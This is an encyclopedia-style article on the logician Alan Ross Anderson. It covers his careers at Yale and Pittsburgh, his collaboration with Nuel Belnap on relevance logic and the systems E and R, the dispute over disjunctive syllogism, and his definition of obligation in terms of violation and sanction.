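# Alan Ross Anderson, logician at Yale and Pittsburgh and editor of Minds and Machines

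## Anderson's career at Yale and Pittsburgh

Alan Ross Anderson (1925–1973) was an American logician who taught philosophy at Yale University and then at the University of Pittsburgh. With his former student Nuel Belnap he developed relevance logic, a family of logics in which A implies B only if A is relevant to B. He also worked on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and proposed defining "ought" in terms of violations. In 1964 he edited *Minds and Machines*, an anthology on machine thought.

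### Training and early papers

Anderson came from Portland, Oregon. He took an MA at Cambridge and then a doctorate at Yale, finishing in 1955 with a dissertation titled *A Finitary System of Logic*. His supervisor was Frederic Fitch, who taught logic at Yale from his own textbook and in his own system. Belnap attended about eight of Fitch's courses in the 1950s, and he told Müller in *Biographical interview with Nuel Belnap* that he learned the method of subproofs from Fitch's book. To prove "if A then B" by this method, one supposes A, indents whatever follows from it, and closes the indented block after deriving B. The layout shows which suppositions each line depends on, which mattered a good deal to Anderson and Belnap when they tried to say when a proof really uses a premise.

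Anderson was interested in the word "if" before he earned his doctorate. The earliest item in *Alan Ross Anderson*, Philosophie.ch's dated bibliography, is a 1951 note on counterfactual conditionals (statements such as "if the match had been dry, it would have lit"), and in 1954 he reviewed several philosophers' papers on the same subject. Between 1954 and 1957 he published a series of short technical papers on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. A reader needs a few terms to follow these papers and nearly everything he wrote afterwards.

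Belnap (1981), in *Entailment and the disjunctive syllogism*, used *entailment* for the connection between two statements when there is a valid argument from one to the other. Logicians mostly agree on this meaning but disagree about which formal "if" captures it.

The simplest candidate is *material implication*, the "if A then B" of classical logic, usually written A ⊃ B. It is true unless A is true and B is false. Suppose nobody ever drops a particular glass. Then "if someone drops this glass, it will turn into gold" is true as a material implication because its first half is false, though most people would call the sentence absurd.

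The Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis offered a stronger conditional, *strict implication*, on which A implies B when A cannot be true while B is false. In symbols this is □(A ⊃ B), where □ means "it is necessary that" and ⊃ is material implication. Strict implication avoids the golden glass problem, since a glass can fall and stay glass. But if A is impossible, it cannot be true while B is false, so it strictly implies every B. Every statement also strictly implies any necessary truth, because a necessary truth cannot be false. Anderson and Belnap came to think that neither result has anything to do with one statement following from another.

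How □ behaves depends on the system. In the calculus M, due to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whatever is necessary is true. Lewis's S4 adds that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, and S5 adds that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Anderson's 1954 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* gave improved decision procedures for S4 and M, which are mechanical tests that determine in a finite number of steps whether a formula is a theorem. He published a correction the next year. His papers of 1956 and 1957 gave independent axioms for S5 and for M, meaning that no axiom follows from the others. These papers dealt with systems devised by other people, but in a 1956 report on normative systems he used □ for a purpose of his own, to define obligation.

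### Yale, Moore and Belnap

Yale was an awkward place to be a logician. Verhaegh (2025), in *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy*, reconstructed the department's hiring from university archives. Charles Hendel, chairman for most of the years from 1940 to 1959, wanted philosophy to stay close to the humanities and complained of a movement to "logicise" everything. When he tried to hire an analytic philosopher, Arthur Pap, to repair the department's reputation, the provost answered that the department was not to increase its numbers in logic and the philosophy of science. Pap eventually came in 1957. Brand Blanshard, the next chairman, spoke of "balance" and hired Belnap, whose work Verhaegh thinks was easy for the department to accept because it questioned classical logic from within. Anderson shared Belnap's objections to classical logic, which may have made him more acceptable to such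 colleagues, though that is a guess. He was highly regarded outside Yale. Leiter Reports' *The US Philosophy Hierarchy Over 50 Years* names him alongside Carl Hempel, Wilfrid Sellars, Blanshard and Pap in explaining why Yale ranked among the leading American departments of the 1950s.

Omar Khayyam Moore, a sociologist then at Yale, held a contract with the Group Psychology Branch of the US Office of Naval Research that funded some of the work on logic. Belnap remembered the project, on "problem solving and social interaction", as a joint one between Anderson and Moore. It paid for a technical report in which Anderson proved completeness theorems for System E, the logic of entailment that he and Belnap were building, and for the printing of Belnap's dissertation on the same subject. Belnap recalled writing a preface on the theme that nobody had conclusively proved the material "totally irrelevant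 to social psychology".

Moore's best-known work was with small children. Lockett (2019), in *The Science of Fun and the War on Poverty*, describes a 1960 experiment in which Moore's daughter, aged two and a half, pressed whatever keys she liked on an electric typewriter, whose keyboard locked after each stroke until an adult said the key's name. Moore called such activities "autotelic". According to OLPC's *Edison Talking Typewriter*, he applied the word to things such as puzzles, games and works of art, which people take up for their own sake and which norms keep separate from the serious business of survival. Anderson worked on the formal side of the partnership. Philosophie.ch lists their joint paper, "Toward a Formal Analysis of Cultural Objects", in the proceedings of the Boston Colloquium for the Philosophy of Science for 1961/1962, published in 1963.

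Anderson's partnership with Belnap mattered far more. Belnap spent 1957–58 at Louvain in Belgium, where the logician Robert Feys gave him Wilhelm Ackermann's article "Begründung einer strengen Implikation" (1956), which set out a "rigorous" implication stricter than Lewis's. Belnap proved something about it without quite knowing what he had proved, and asked Feys who in America could help. Feys suggested Kurt Gödel, but Belnap was too intimidated to approach him and went to Anderson instead. He had once heard Anderson take over a lecture of Fitch's and had thought him a wonderful teacher. By Belnap's account, when he asked Anderson whether he knew anybody who knew about Ackermann's system, Anderson sang, "I do."

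Anderson and Belnap published an abstract modifying Ackermann's system in 1958 and a paper on its modalities in 1959, and by 1962 they had also published "The Pure Calculus of Entailment" and "Tautological Entailments" (publication list in Belnap, *Nuel Belnap*). Belnap was meanwhile supposed to be writing a dissertation on the nature of existence under the metaphysician Paul Weiss, but had not been doing so. Around February or March 1960, Anderson asked why he did not submit the logic instead. Belnap had not known this was allowed. He put the dissertation together in six weeks, with Anderson now as his official supervisor, and received his doctorate that year.

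Belnap said that he and Anderson wrote by sitting down and composing sentences together, which he agreed was uncommon among philosophers. Grants from the National Science Foundation, on which they took turns as principal investigator, paid for secretaries and undergraduate research assistants, including Jon Barwise, who later became a prominent logician. Anderson evidently explained things well. In Daily Nous' *Nuel Belnap (1930-2024)* (2024), the philosopher Anil Gupta quotes Belnap's remark that Anderson's presentations "pleased the sensibilities as well as the intellect".

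### The move to Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh was then building a philosophy department almost from scratch. According to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *a brief history*, the academic vice chancellor, Charles Peake, appointed the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum in 1960 to create a first-class research centre, and Nicholas Rescher joined in 1961. Brandom (2004), in *Pitt's Philosophy Department*, credits Peake with seeing an opportunity in the tensions at Yale and persuading a group of its philosophers to come.

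Verhaegh uses archival letters to describe the tensions at Yale. In December 1962 the new Yale chairman, John E. Smith, told Belnap that the department would not reappoint him. A few weeks later Wilfrid Sellars, Yale's most prominent analytic philosopher, accepted an offer from Pittsburgh, and Verhaegh thinks the decision about Belnap was probably part of the reason. Sellars arrived in 1963 and brought Belnap and the ethicist Jerome Schneewind with him.

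Anderson moved to Pittsburgh later, and nothing in Belnap's account suggests that Yale was pushing him out. He seems to have been drawn by Belnap himself and the chance to go on working in the same building. Anderson went to Manchester on a Fulbright fellowship, in 1964 as Belnap remembered it, to work with Arthur Prior, the founder of tense logic. While he was away, Belnap lobbied for him in Pittsburgh, where there were no committees to convince, only the chancellor and Peake. Belnap called persuading them "the hard part" and dated the appointment to 1965.

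The best-supported date for Anderson's move to Pittsburgh is 1965, though it rests mainly on Belnap's memory. Belnap was speaking in 2012, at the age of eighty-two, and he hedged the year of the Fulbright but not the year of the move. Verhaegh writes that Yale lost the four philosophers to Pittsburgh "in just two years", which fits a sequence that starts with Sellars in 1963 and ends with Anderson in 1965. University web pages are no more reliable for such dates. The University of Pittsburgh's *Nuel Belnap* has Belnap teaching there from 1961, but Smith's letter shows that he was still at Yale at the end of 1962. Belnap did not mention Anderson's rank at either university.

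The departures hurt Yale badly. In the reputational surveys that Verhaegh cites, its philosophy department fell from second place in 1957 to seventh in 1969 and thirteenth in 1982, while Pittsburgh's rose from eighth in 1964 to fourth and then third. Anderson was only partly responsible for this shift, and in small part, since he was one of four who left and Sellars was the famous one. But the move mattered a great deal for relevance logic, because it put both of the field's founders in a department that was taking in about twenty graduate students a year.

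### Pittsburgh, 1965 to 1973

Several of those students went into the subject. J. Michael Dunn and Robert K. Meyer, whom Belnap remembered from the graduate programme, became major contributors to the big book he and Anderson were writing. Alasdair Urquhart, who came from Edinburgh, wrote his dissertation, *The Semantics of Entailment*, under Anderson and Belnap and received his doctorate in 1973.

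Anderson's own papers from these years covered a wider range of subjects than the collaboration. In 1967 he published "Some Nasty Problems in the Formal Logic of Ethics" and reprinted his report on normative systems in a volume that Rescher edited. In 1970 he published a paper on the logic of legal rights and duties, as the jurist Wesley Hohfeld had classified them, and another on the liar paradox. "St. Paul's Epistle to Titus", the paper on the paradox, is named after the letter in which Paul quotes a Cretan saying that Cretans always lie. Anderson was also American treasurer of the Mind Association, the British society behind the journal *Mind*. He kept a hundred dollars or two in a bank account and paid the occasional bill, and Belnap took over the post after him.

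In 1971 Pittsburgh founded a separate department of history and philosophy of science. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *History*, it grew out of an interdisciplinary graduate programme set up in 1969, after the historian and philosopher of science Larry Laudan joined the history department. Faculty from history and philosophy submitted a prospectus in 1970, and Chancellor Wesley Posvar approved it in June 1971. That autumn the department had two primary members, Laudan and Ted McGuire, and a larger group of secondary members who kept their posts elsewhere. Anderson was among these original secondary members, as were Belnap, Grünbaum, Rescher and Sellars. The university's history does not name the people who wrote the prospectus, so it does not show whether Anderson helped plan the department.

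### Memorials and posthumous works

Anderson died in Pittsburgh in 1973, in his late forties. Belnap published a three-page memorial note in the journal *Metaphilosophy* the following year, and the philosopher Joseph Agassi announced a memorial fund in the journals *Synthese* and *Inquiry* (the latter is Agassi (1974), *Alan Ross Anderson memorial fund*). Belnap also collected money for a memorial. Graduate students and colleagues gave what they could, but by his account it "didn't amount to much", and it took a substantial later gift from Anderson's widow to endow a chair. The reference entry *Belnap, Nuel* lists him as Alan Ross Anderson Lecturer in 1983–84 and as Alan Ross Anderson Distinguished Professor from 1984. Gupta held the chair after him, according to Pitt Chronicle's *Philosophy at Pitt*. Pittsburgh also has an Alan Ross Anderson Fellowship for graduate students, which the philosopher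 John MacFarlane held in 1995 and again in 2000, according to his own page, *John MacFarlane*.

Much of Anderson's work was published only after his death. "What Do Symbols Symbolize?", a paper on Platonism in mathematics, appeared in 1974 with a discussion in which he had taken part. In 1975 Yale University Press published *The Logical Enterprise*, a collection of essays for Fitch that Anderson had edited with Ruth Barcan Marcus and Richard Martin. It included Anderson's paper on the treatment of consistency by Fitch, his former teacher. His essay on von Wright's theory of entailment was published in 1989 in the Library of Living Philosophers volume on von Wright.

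Anderson's main work was *Entailment: The Logic of Relevance and Necessity*. Bibliographies usually date its first volume to 1975, but the Association for Symbolic Logic's review, *Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel D. Belnap Jr. Entailment* (1977), gives 1975 as the copyright year and 1976 as the publication year. The volume runs to more than 540 pages. Belnap was firm that it is as much Anderson's book as his own, saying that Anderson "had his hands on every bit of it". A review titled *Entailment* also counts Dunn and Meyer as major contributing authors and names eleven other contributors, including Urquhart. The second volume, with Dunn as a third author, appeared in 1992, nineteen years after Anderson's death. According to the description in Belnap and Dunn (1975), it was originally meant to cover topics that the first had left out, such as quantification, the logic of "all" and "some". By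 1992 the field had grown enough to need a bibliography of 3,000 items.

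## Anderson and Belnap's case that premises must be relevant to conclusions

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. For example, if it is raining and not raining, then the moon is made of cheese. Logicians call this result explosion, and it also holds for Lewis's strict implication. Lewis thought it was more than a quirk of his definition, and in *Symbolic Logic* (1932), written with C. H. Langford, he derived an arbitrary conclusion from a contradiction using steps that almost everyone accepts. To reject explosion, Anderson and Belnap had to find a faulty step in his proof.

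### Lewis's proof

Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The proof has five lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P ∧ ¬P | Assumption |
| 2 | P | From line 1 |
| 3 | ¬P | From line 1 |
| 4 | P ∨ Q | From line 2, since an "or" statement is true if one half is |
| 5 | Q | From lines 3 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism |

Q can be any statement. The argument is much older than Lewis. Read (1988), in *Relevant Logic*, traced it to Alexander Neckam, who wrote around 1200. Neckam started from "Socrates is a man and Socrates is not a man" and concluded that Socrates is a stone, adding that the same method would make him a goat, a rose or a lily.

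Few logicians object to lines 2 and 3, so the remaining options are to reject line 4, line 5, or the assumption that a chain of valid steps is itself valid. MacFarlane's course handout *Relevance Logic* (2016) sets out the drawbacks of each. William Parry rejected line 4 by requiring that a conclusion contain no variable missing from the premises, but it is hard to think of anything more relevant to "P or Q" than P. Timothy Smiley proposed accepting every step and denying that line 5 follows from line 1. Anderson and Belnap rejected this, writing that any criterion on which entailment is not transitive "is ipso facto wrong". The only option left was to reject disjunctive syllogism, the rule used to derive line 5.

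In *Tautological entailments* (1962), Anderson and Belnap argued that Lewis's proof uses "or" in two different senses. In the truth-functional sense, "P or Q" is true if either half is true. In the stronger sense, which they called intensional, the halves must also be connected, so that if P had not been true, Q would have been. "The sky is blue or yellow" is true in the truth-functional sense because the sky is blue, but it does not follow that the sky would have been yellow if it had not been blue. Anderson and Belnap held that line 4 is valid only for the truth-functional "or" and line 5 only for the intensional one, so neither sense makes both lines valid.

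### Systems E and R

Anderson and Belnap also needed a positive account of entailment. They wanted a conditional, written →, that they could read as "entails" and nest, as in A→(B→C). Ackermann's rigorous implication gave them most of what they wanted. In *E, R and γ* (1969), Meyer and Dunn count it among the logics free of paradoxes such as A∧¬A→B and A→(B→B).

Ackermann's system contained a rule, which he labelled γ (gamma), for inferring B from A and ¬A∨B. This is disjunctive syllogism with the negation in a different place. The matching entailment, A∧(¬A∨B)→B, was not a theorem of his system, and Anderson and Belnap thought that a logic of entailment should not include a rule that no entailment backed. *Failures of γ* (Øgaard and Standefer 2025) describes System E as Ackermann's system without γ. Dropping the rule is a radical change because the material implication A⊃B is ¬A∨B, so γ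 is what lets one argue from A and A⊃B to B. Without it, material implication hardly deserves the name. Anderson and Belnap denied that it was a kind of implication at all, any more than a blunderbuss is a kind of buss.

Their proof method makes the demand for relevance precise. It uses the subproofs that Belnap had learned from Fitch, with numbers added. Each assumption gets its own number, and each later line carries the numbers of all the assumptions used to reach it. One may close a subproof and conclude "if A then B" only if the number of A appears on B. Here is what happens to A→(B→A), which is a theorem for material implication:

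1. Assume A, with the number {1}.
2. Inside that subproof, assume B, with the number {2}.
3. Repeat A inside the inner subproof. It still carries only {1}.
4. To conclude B→A, line 3 would have to carry the number 2. It does not, so the proof stops here.

Nobody used B to get A. Classical logic lets an assumption stand idle in this way, whereas E and R both forbid it.

E also has a restriction, taken from Lewis's S4, that only a statement whose main connective is → may be carried into a subproof. R drops this restriction but keeps the numbers that track which assumptions are used. As a result, A→((A→B)→B) is a theorem of R but not of E. To prove it in R, one assumes A {1}, then assumes A→B {2} in an inner subproof, carries A into it, and derives B {1,2}. Both subproofs can close because both assumptions were used to derive B. In E, the proof fails because A cannot be carried into the inner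 subproof unless its main connective is →.

The reason for the restriction is clearest when B is A itself. The theorem then reads A→((A→A)→A). Since A→A is a truth of logic, whatever it entails must be necessary, and in E "(A→A)→A" serves as a definition of "A is necessary". With this theorem in E, every truth would entail its own necessity, and rain would entail that it necessarily rains. R's arrow expresses relevance without necessity, so the theorem does no harm there. (Anderson later used R to define obligation.)

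A formula built only from arrows can be a theorem of both R and S4 without being a theorem of E. MacFarlane gives Saul Kripke's example, A→((A→(A→B))→(A→B)). It can be proved in S4 because the first A may go unused, and in R because A may be carried into the inner subproof, but E allows neither.

Both systems meet the *variable-sharing condition*: if A→B is a theorem, then A and B share at least one propositional variable (a letter such as p or q that stands for an arbitrary statement). Belnap published the result for E in 1960. The condition rules out all three examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* (1998) list of paradoxes of strict implication: p∧¬p→q, p→(q→q) and p→(q∨¬q). The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The two sides of p→(q→p) share p, but the formula is still not a theorem because q is not used in deriving p.

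### A test for tautological entailments

Anderson and Belnap had a mechanical test for entailments with a single arrow and only "and", "or" and "not" on either side of it. An atom, here, is a variable or its negation. The premise is rewritten as groups of atoms joined by "and", with "or" between the groups, and the conclusion as groups of atoms joined by "or", with "and" between the groups. The entailment passes if every group in the premise shares an atom with every group in the conclusion. Those that pass are called *tautological entailments*. Shramko and colleagues (2017) report Belnap's observation that these are exactly the entailments of this form provable in E.

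| Entailment | Premise after rewriting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p∧q → p∨r | p∧q | p is on both sides | Passes |
| p∧¬p → q | p∧¬p | Neither p nor ¬p is q | Fails |
| p∧(¬p∨q) → q | (p∧¬p) ∨ (p∧q) | p∧q contains q, but p∧¬p does not | Fails |

The last row shows how closely disjunctive syllogism is tied to explosion. Its premise amounts to "either p and not p, or p and q". The conclusion q follows easily from "p and q", but it follows from "p and not p" only by explosion. A logician who rejects explosion but otherwise treats "and" and "or" in the usual way must therefore reject disjunctive syllogism too.

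Adding a premise that rules out the contradiction does not help. The statement ¬(p∧¬p) is rewritten as ¬p∨p, and multiplying this into the premise still leaves a group containing only p and ¬p, which shares nothing with q. So a relevance logician who thinks disjunctive syllogism is safe in consistent situations cannot make it an entailment by adding p's consistency as a premise in this form.

The failure also appears when statements can take four truth values: true, false, both and neither. If p is both and q is only false, then p and ¬p are each at least true, and so is ¬p∨q, but q is not true. Belnap gave the values a practical reading in "How a computer should think". A computer may receive data from several people, one of whom enters a statement while another enters its negation. The value "both" then means that people have entered both, and doesn't imply that the world is contradictory.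 Under classical logic, one such contradiction about baseball would let the computer answer yes to every question on any other subject, but Belnap's tables keep the contradiction from affecting unrelated answers.

### The dispute over disjunctive syllogism

Most philosophers who hear that disjunctive syllogism is invalid don't believe it. If one of two things is true and it isn't the first, it seems it must be the second. Jonathan Bennett defended Lewis at length in a 1969 paper, *Entailment*, which shares its title with Anderson and Belnap's later book. He granted that "P or Q" in the truth-functional sense does not support "if P had not been true, Q would have been", but he saw no argument from this to the claim that P∨Q and ¬P together fail to entail Q.

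In Bennett's best example, you know that Smith is a US senator, and you tell me that he is a senator or a representative. I find out that he is not a representative and conclude that he is a senator. On Anderson and Belnap's account, your "or" seems to be truth-functional, since you believed the statement only because you believed one half of it. So either my argument was invalid, which is hard to accept, or I had to take your "or" in a different sense from yours. Bennett concluded that the difference lies in people's grounds for saying "or" and not in what the word means.

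In 1981 the logician John Burgess made a similar objection using invented cases of everyday reasoning. In one, a card player rules out a possibility using an answer that the rules of the game make truth-functional. Burgess thought such cases could not be read intensionally.

The defence is that the hearer and the card player both have a reason for the premise that would still hold if they learned that one half was false. The hearer trusts the speaker's word about Smith and so is already entitled to "if he is not a representative, he is a senator". With this stronger premise, the hearer's inference is valid in E and R. Read contrasts this with someone whose only ground for "P or Q" is P. If that person learns that P is false, they lose their ground for the "or" statement and should not go on to infer Q. This explains much of ordinary usage. Bennett himself remarked that people rarely say "P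 or Q" when they are in a position to say P. Daily use is therefore weaker evidence for the truth-functional rule than it first appears. But losing one's reason for a premise does not show that the inference from it is invalid, and Bennett could accept everything Read says about the reasoner.

Read has a more direct argument, which concerns "if". Suppose that Roy has claimed that John was in Edinburgh and Crispin has denied it. Then these two premises seem true:

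- If John was in Edinburgh, Roy was right.
- It is not the case that if Crispin was right, so was Roy.

With material implication, one can validly conclude that if John was in Edinburgh, *Crispin* was right. That is absurd, so "if" is not material implication. Read then relies on the principle that Q follows from P and some other premises exactly when "if P then Q" follows from those other premises alone. Given this principle and explosion, "if P then Q" follows from ¬P, and similar reasoning shows that "if" is material after all. Read concludes that the classical account of validity must be rejected.

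A classical logician can either say that the strange conditionals are true but misleading to assert, a reply associated with Paul Grice, or restrict the principle about "if", as modal logicians do for strict implication. Read answers the modal version by replacing John's whereabouts with Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), which is necessarily true or necessarily false. The example is a good objection to both material and strict accounts of "if". It is less decisive about entailment, because one can hold, as MacFarlane notes many philosophers now do, that "if" and "entails" are different notions.

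MacFarlane also questions the original motivation. Relevance logicians often point out that nobody who discovered a contradiction in their own beliefs would infer that they were a pumpkin. But the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished working out what premises imply from revising one's beliefs. Someone may believe that trees must shed their leaves every year to live, and that pines do not shed theirs. These beliefs imply that pines cannot live more than a year, but the person should give up one of the beliefs instead of accepting that conclusion. People's refusal to draw arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction may likewise reflect good sense about revising beliefs, in which case it is little evidence about entailment. This seems right, but it has less force against cases like Belnap's computer, which may have to keep answering questions before anyone can find out which entry is wrong.

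### Anderson's open problems

In 1963 Anderson published a list of open problems about entailment. Three of them shaped the field: whether applying the rule γ to theorems of E yields only theorems, whether E has a decision procedure, and what semantics would fit the whole system.

A rule can fail for arbitrary premises and still hold for theorems, so the problem about γ was whether B is a theorem of E whenever A and ¬A∨B are. Anderson thought this might be true "by a sort of lucky accident", and he and Belnap expected to find the missing proof through what Belnap called "hard work and a clean life". In 1969 Meyer and Dunn proved that γ holds for the theorems of E, and also for those of R.

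For some logics, there is a short proof that B is a theorem whenever A and ¬A∨B are. Suppose a logic is consistent, and an "or" statement is a theorem only if one of its halves is. If A and ¬A∨B are theorems, then ¬A or B is a theorem, and consistency rules out ¬A, so B is a theorem. But in R, p∨¬p is a theorem and neither half is, so Meyer and Dunn needed a harder, algebraic argument. Anderson and Belnap included the result in their first volume but complained that it guarantees only that a proof of B exists, not one related in any "heartwarming way" to the proofs of A and ¬A∨B.

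γ holds in both E and R, but Read notes in the corrected edition of his book that it fails for relevant arithmetic, which adds the usual axioms for the whole numbers to a relevance logic. Øgaard and Standefer found that it also fails in a wide range of other systems. For example, suppose the axiom A∨(A→B) is added to R. One instance is ¬(p→p) ∨ (¬(p→p)→q). Since p→p is a theorem, γ would yield ¬(p→p)→q, whose two sides share no variable. Anyone who wants this axiom therefore has to give up either γ or relevance. They also showed that γ fails when E is extended with a certain "or" axiom that R already proves, so a system's strength does not determine whether γ holds. They suggest treating γ as a test of coherence when choosing between logics, on the grounds that a *provable* material implication ought to behave like a real one.

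In the early 1970s, Urquhart developed a semantics based on pieces of information. A piece x supports A→B if, for every piece y that supports A, combining x with y gives a piece that supports B. This semantics matches R exactly when the arrow is the only connective, but once "and" and "or" are added, some formulas are valid in his models that are not provable in R.

Richard Routley and Robert Meyer found models that do fit the full systems. Instead of combining pieces of information, they used a relation among three points. A→B is true at a if, for any b and c such that a, b and c stand in the relation, B is true at c whenever A is true at b. For negation, they gave each point a a partner a*, and made ¬A true at a when A is not true at a*. If p is true at a but not at a*, then p and ¬p are both true at a, while q may be untrue there. This is a counterexample to both explosion and disjunctive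 syllogism.

The philosopher Jack Copeland objected in 1979 that this was mathematics without meaning. He argued that nobody had said what the three-place relation or the star stood for, so the clause for ¬ could hardly explain what "not" means or why disjunctive syllogism fails for it. One reply is to interpret the relation in terms of information, roughly as Urquhart did. When the relation holds between a, b and c, c contains whatever one gets by applying the information in a to the information in b. This makes some sense of the arrow but less of the star. Read instead holds that a formal semantics only translates one formalism into another, so it is not a theory of meaning, and that meaning comes from the rules for asserting and proving statements. If he is right, relevance logic is no worse off here than its rivals, but its defenders cannot cite the Routley–Meyer models as independent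 evidence that disjunctive syllogism is invalid.

In 1984, after Anderson's death, Urquhart proved that neither E nor R has a decision procedure, a method for determining whether any given formula is a theorem. He used ideas from projective geometry to show that a decision procedure for either logic would also solve a problem about algebraic equations already known to be unsolvable. A year earlier, *A decision procedure for the system "E"*, published in *Studia Logica*, had proposed such a method for E.

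Parts of the systems remain decidable. The test for tautological entailments decides one such part, and Kripke showed in 1959 that the arrow-only parts of E and R are also decidable. The arrow-only part of ticket entailment, a weaker relative of E, was much harder to settle. According to TLCA's list of open problems, Anderson and Belnap raised the question in their first volume, and several very able people failed to answer it. Vincent Padovani, and separately Katalin Bimbó and Dunn, eventually proved it decidable.

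### The two volumes of *Entailment* and current work

The first volume of *Entailment* (1975) builds up the system E in stages, starting with the arrow alone, then adding negation, treating tautological entailments, and putting the full system together. The last part covers related systems, including R, ticket entailment and Parry's analytic implication. A separate section covers disjunctive syllogism and the proof about γ. The volume does not cover the Routley–Meyer semantics, an omission that Read counted among the reasons newcomers found the subject hard to get into.

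The second volume (1992) covers semantics and quantifiers, returns to Ackermann's original systems, and collects the proofs of decidability and undecidability, including one for ticket entailment as a whole. Belnap's four-valued logic for computers appears near the end, among the applications. It has since become a subject in its own right, called Belnap–Dunn logic. In *An invitation to New Essays on Belnap-Dunn logic*, Omori and Wansing trace its development from tautological entailments.

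Logicians are also still working on Anderson and Belnap's main project. French (2026) reviewed Edwin Mares's 2024 book *The Logic of Entailment and its History*, which offers a new theory of entailment. Mares keeps a proof system with labels on its lines and ties it closely to a semantics adapted from Kit Fine's models. In the opening chapter, *Why Entailment?*, he asks how anyone could tell whether a theory of entailment has succeeded, and observes that over the last century logicians most often judged such theories by their fit with intuition.

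## Anderson's definition of obligation through violation

Anderson's other long-running project, in deontic logic, was a definition of "ought". He first set it out in 1956 using Lewis's strict implication, two years before his first abstract with Belnap. In 1967 he restated it in System R.

### Deontic logic after von Wright

In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace deontic logic as an academic field to a 1951 paper by von Wright. Anderson had studied von Wright's modal calculus, M. In deontic logic, Op means "it ought to be that p". Then p is forbidden if ¬p is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Necessity and possibility are related in a similar way, since p is possible if ¬p is not necessary. But whatever is necessary is true, while Op does not imply p, because people often fail to do what they ought to do.

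Logicians soon turned von Wright's system into what they now call standard deontic logic. It adds three principles to classical logic:

- If p ought to be so, and p⊃q ought to be so, then q ought to be so.
- Whatever ought to be so is permitted.
- If p is a theorem, then p ought to be so.

Von Wright did not accept the last principle, because he thought that "A or not A" need not be obligatory. Hilpinen and McNamara, in a historical survey, note that in his system this matters only when nothing is obligatory, and many logicians thought the difference too small to worry about. They also consider the name "standard" misleading, because most researchers probably doubt at least one of the standard system's principles.

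### The definition of 1956

Anderson (1956), in *The formal analysis of normative systems*, a 99-page report, proposed defining O instead of taking it as basic. He published shorter versions in the *American Sociological Review* in 1957, with Moore, and in *Mind* in 1958. He drew on Herbert Bohnert, who had treated commands as abbreviated statements of alternatives, roughly "do this or face the penalty". Anderson's definition is:

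Op = □(¬p ⊃ S)

Here S means that a sanction is due or that someone has violated a norm. Suppose Ann has a library book due on Friday. Let p be "Ann returns the book by Friday" and S be "Ann is liable to a fine". Ann ought to return the book by Friday because she cannot fail to do so without becoming liable to a fine. She may read it on the bus if she can do that without becoming liable to a fine. The "cannot" has to mean something like "cannot, given the library's rules", since no law of logic connects late books with fines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) says it is unclear which kind of necessity the definition needs.

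Anderson also assumed that S is avoidable, ◇¬S, where ◇ means "it is possible that". This is enough to prove that whatever is obligatory is permitted:

1. Suppose p is both obligatory and forbidden. Then □(¬p⊃S) and □(p⊃S).
2. In every possible situation either p or ¬p is true, so S is true in all of them. That is, □S.
3. This contradicts ◇¬S. So if p is obligatory, it is not forbidden, which means that it is permitted.

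A similar argument shows that "ought" implies "can". S is false in some possible situation. If p is obligatory, p must be true in that situation, because otherwise S would be true there. So p is possible.

The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently developed a parallel definition. He defined Op as □(d⊃p), where the constant d can be read as "all normative demands are met". If d is the same as ¬S, the two definitions are equivalent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Kanger's paper circulated as a typescript in 1950 and was published in 1957, so he probably had the idea first. Leibniz anticipated both by describing the obligatory as what is necessary for being a good person.

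With Anderson's definition and the axiom ◇¬S, even the weakest of the usual modal logics proves every theorem of standard deontic logic, and nothing further expressible with O alone. If whatever is necessary is also true, as Anderson intended, the logic also proves O(Op⊃p), the principle that it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled. Hilpinen and McNamara conclude that the standard system is too weak from Anderson's standpoint.

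### What S means

Anderson read S as liability to a sanction, in reply to the objection that people often escape punishment. Ann may keep the book for a year and never pay a fine, but she still ought to have returned it. The definition would be wrong if S meant that someone actually punishes her, but she is liable to the fine whether or not anyone collects it.

This reply makes it harder to say what S means without using the notion of obligation. Being liable to a fine may just mean that the library is permitted to fine you, and permission is one of the notions the definition was supposed to explain. Kanger's d has a similar problem, since a normative demand is more or less an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the definition is formally useful even if this problem isn't solved, but that its philosophical significance depends on solving it. Kalinowski likewise argued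 that Anderson's reduction of the logic of norms to the logic of necessity succeeds only if S is purely descriptive, as Anderson thought it was.

Philosophers had read the absence of S as "the good thing", "the law" and even "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose". In *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, Lokhorst (2006) complained that most of these readings "sound like poetry rather than logic". He added quantifiers over statements, so that one can write "every p that ought to be so is so", and showed that this is provably equivalent to the absence of a violation. An unfulfilled obligation implies a violation, so if there is no violation, all obligations are fulfilled. Conversely, it is trivially obligatory that there be no violation, so if all obligations are fulfilled, there is none. The result holds for Anderson's relevant version and for most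 of the others.

Lokhorst also showed that in these systems one can instead take O as basic and define the constant from it. This doesn't prove that Anderson's definition is circular. The equivalence holds even if S means only that a fine is due, because "obligation" then means only what one must do to avoid a fine. So the logic does not settle whether obligation or violation comes first. For the rules of a library or a game, it seems reasonable to start with violations, since the rules specify what counts as one. It is much less clear that anyone can describe a moral violation without already using the idea of what people ought to do.

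### The Good Samaritan and necessary truths

Prior (1958) discussed this approach to ethics in *Escapism*. The title fits because, on Anderson's definition, an act is obligatory if escaping S requires it. Patrick Nowell-Smith and E. J. Lemmon continued the discussion in *Mind* in 1960 under the same title. Prior's essay is the source of what philosophers now call the Good Samaritan paradox.

Suppose Ann helps a man who has been robbed. This cannot be true unless someone robbed him. Robbery is forbidden, so the robbery strictly implies S. It follows that "Ann helps a man who has been robbed" also strictly implies S, and is therefore forbidden.

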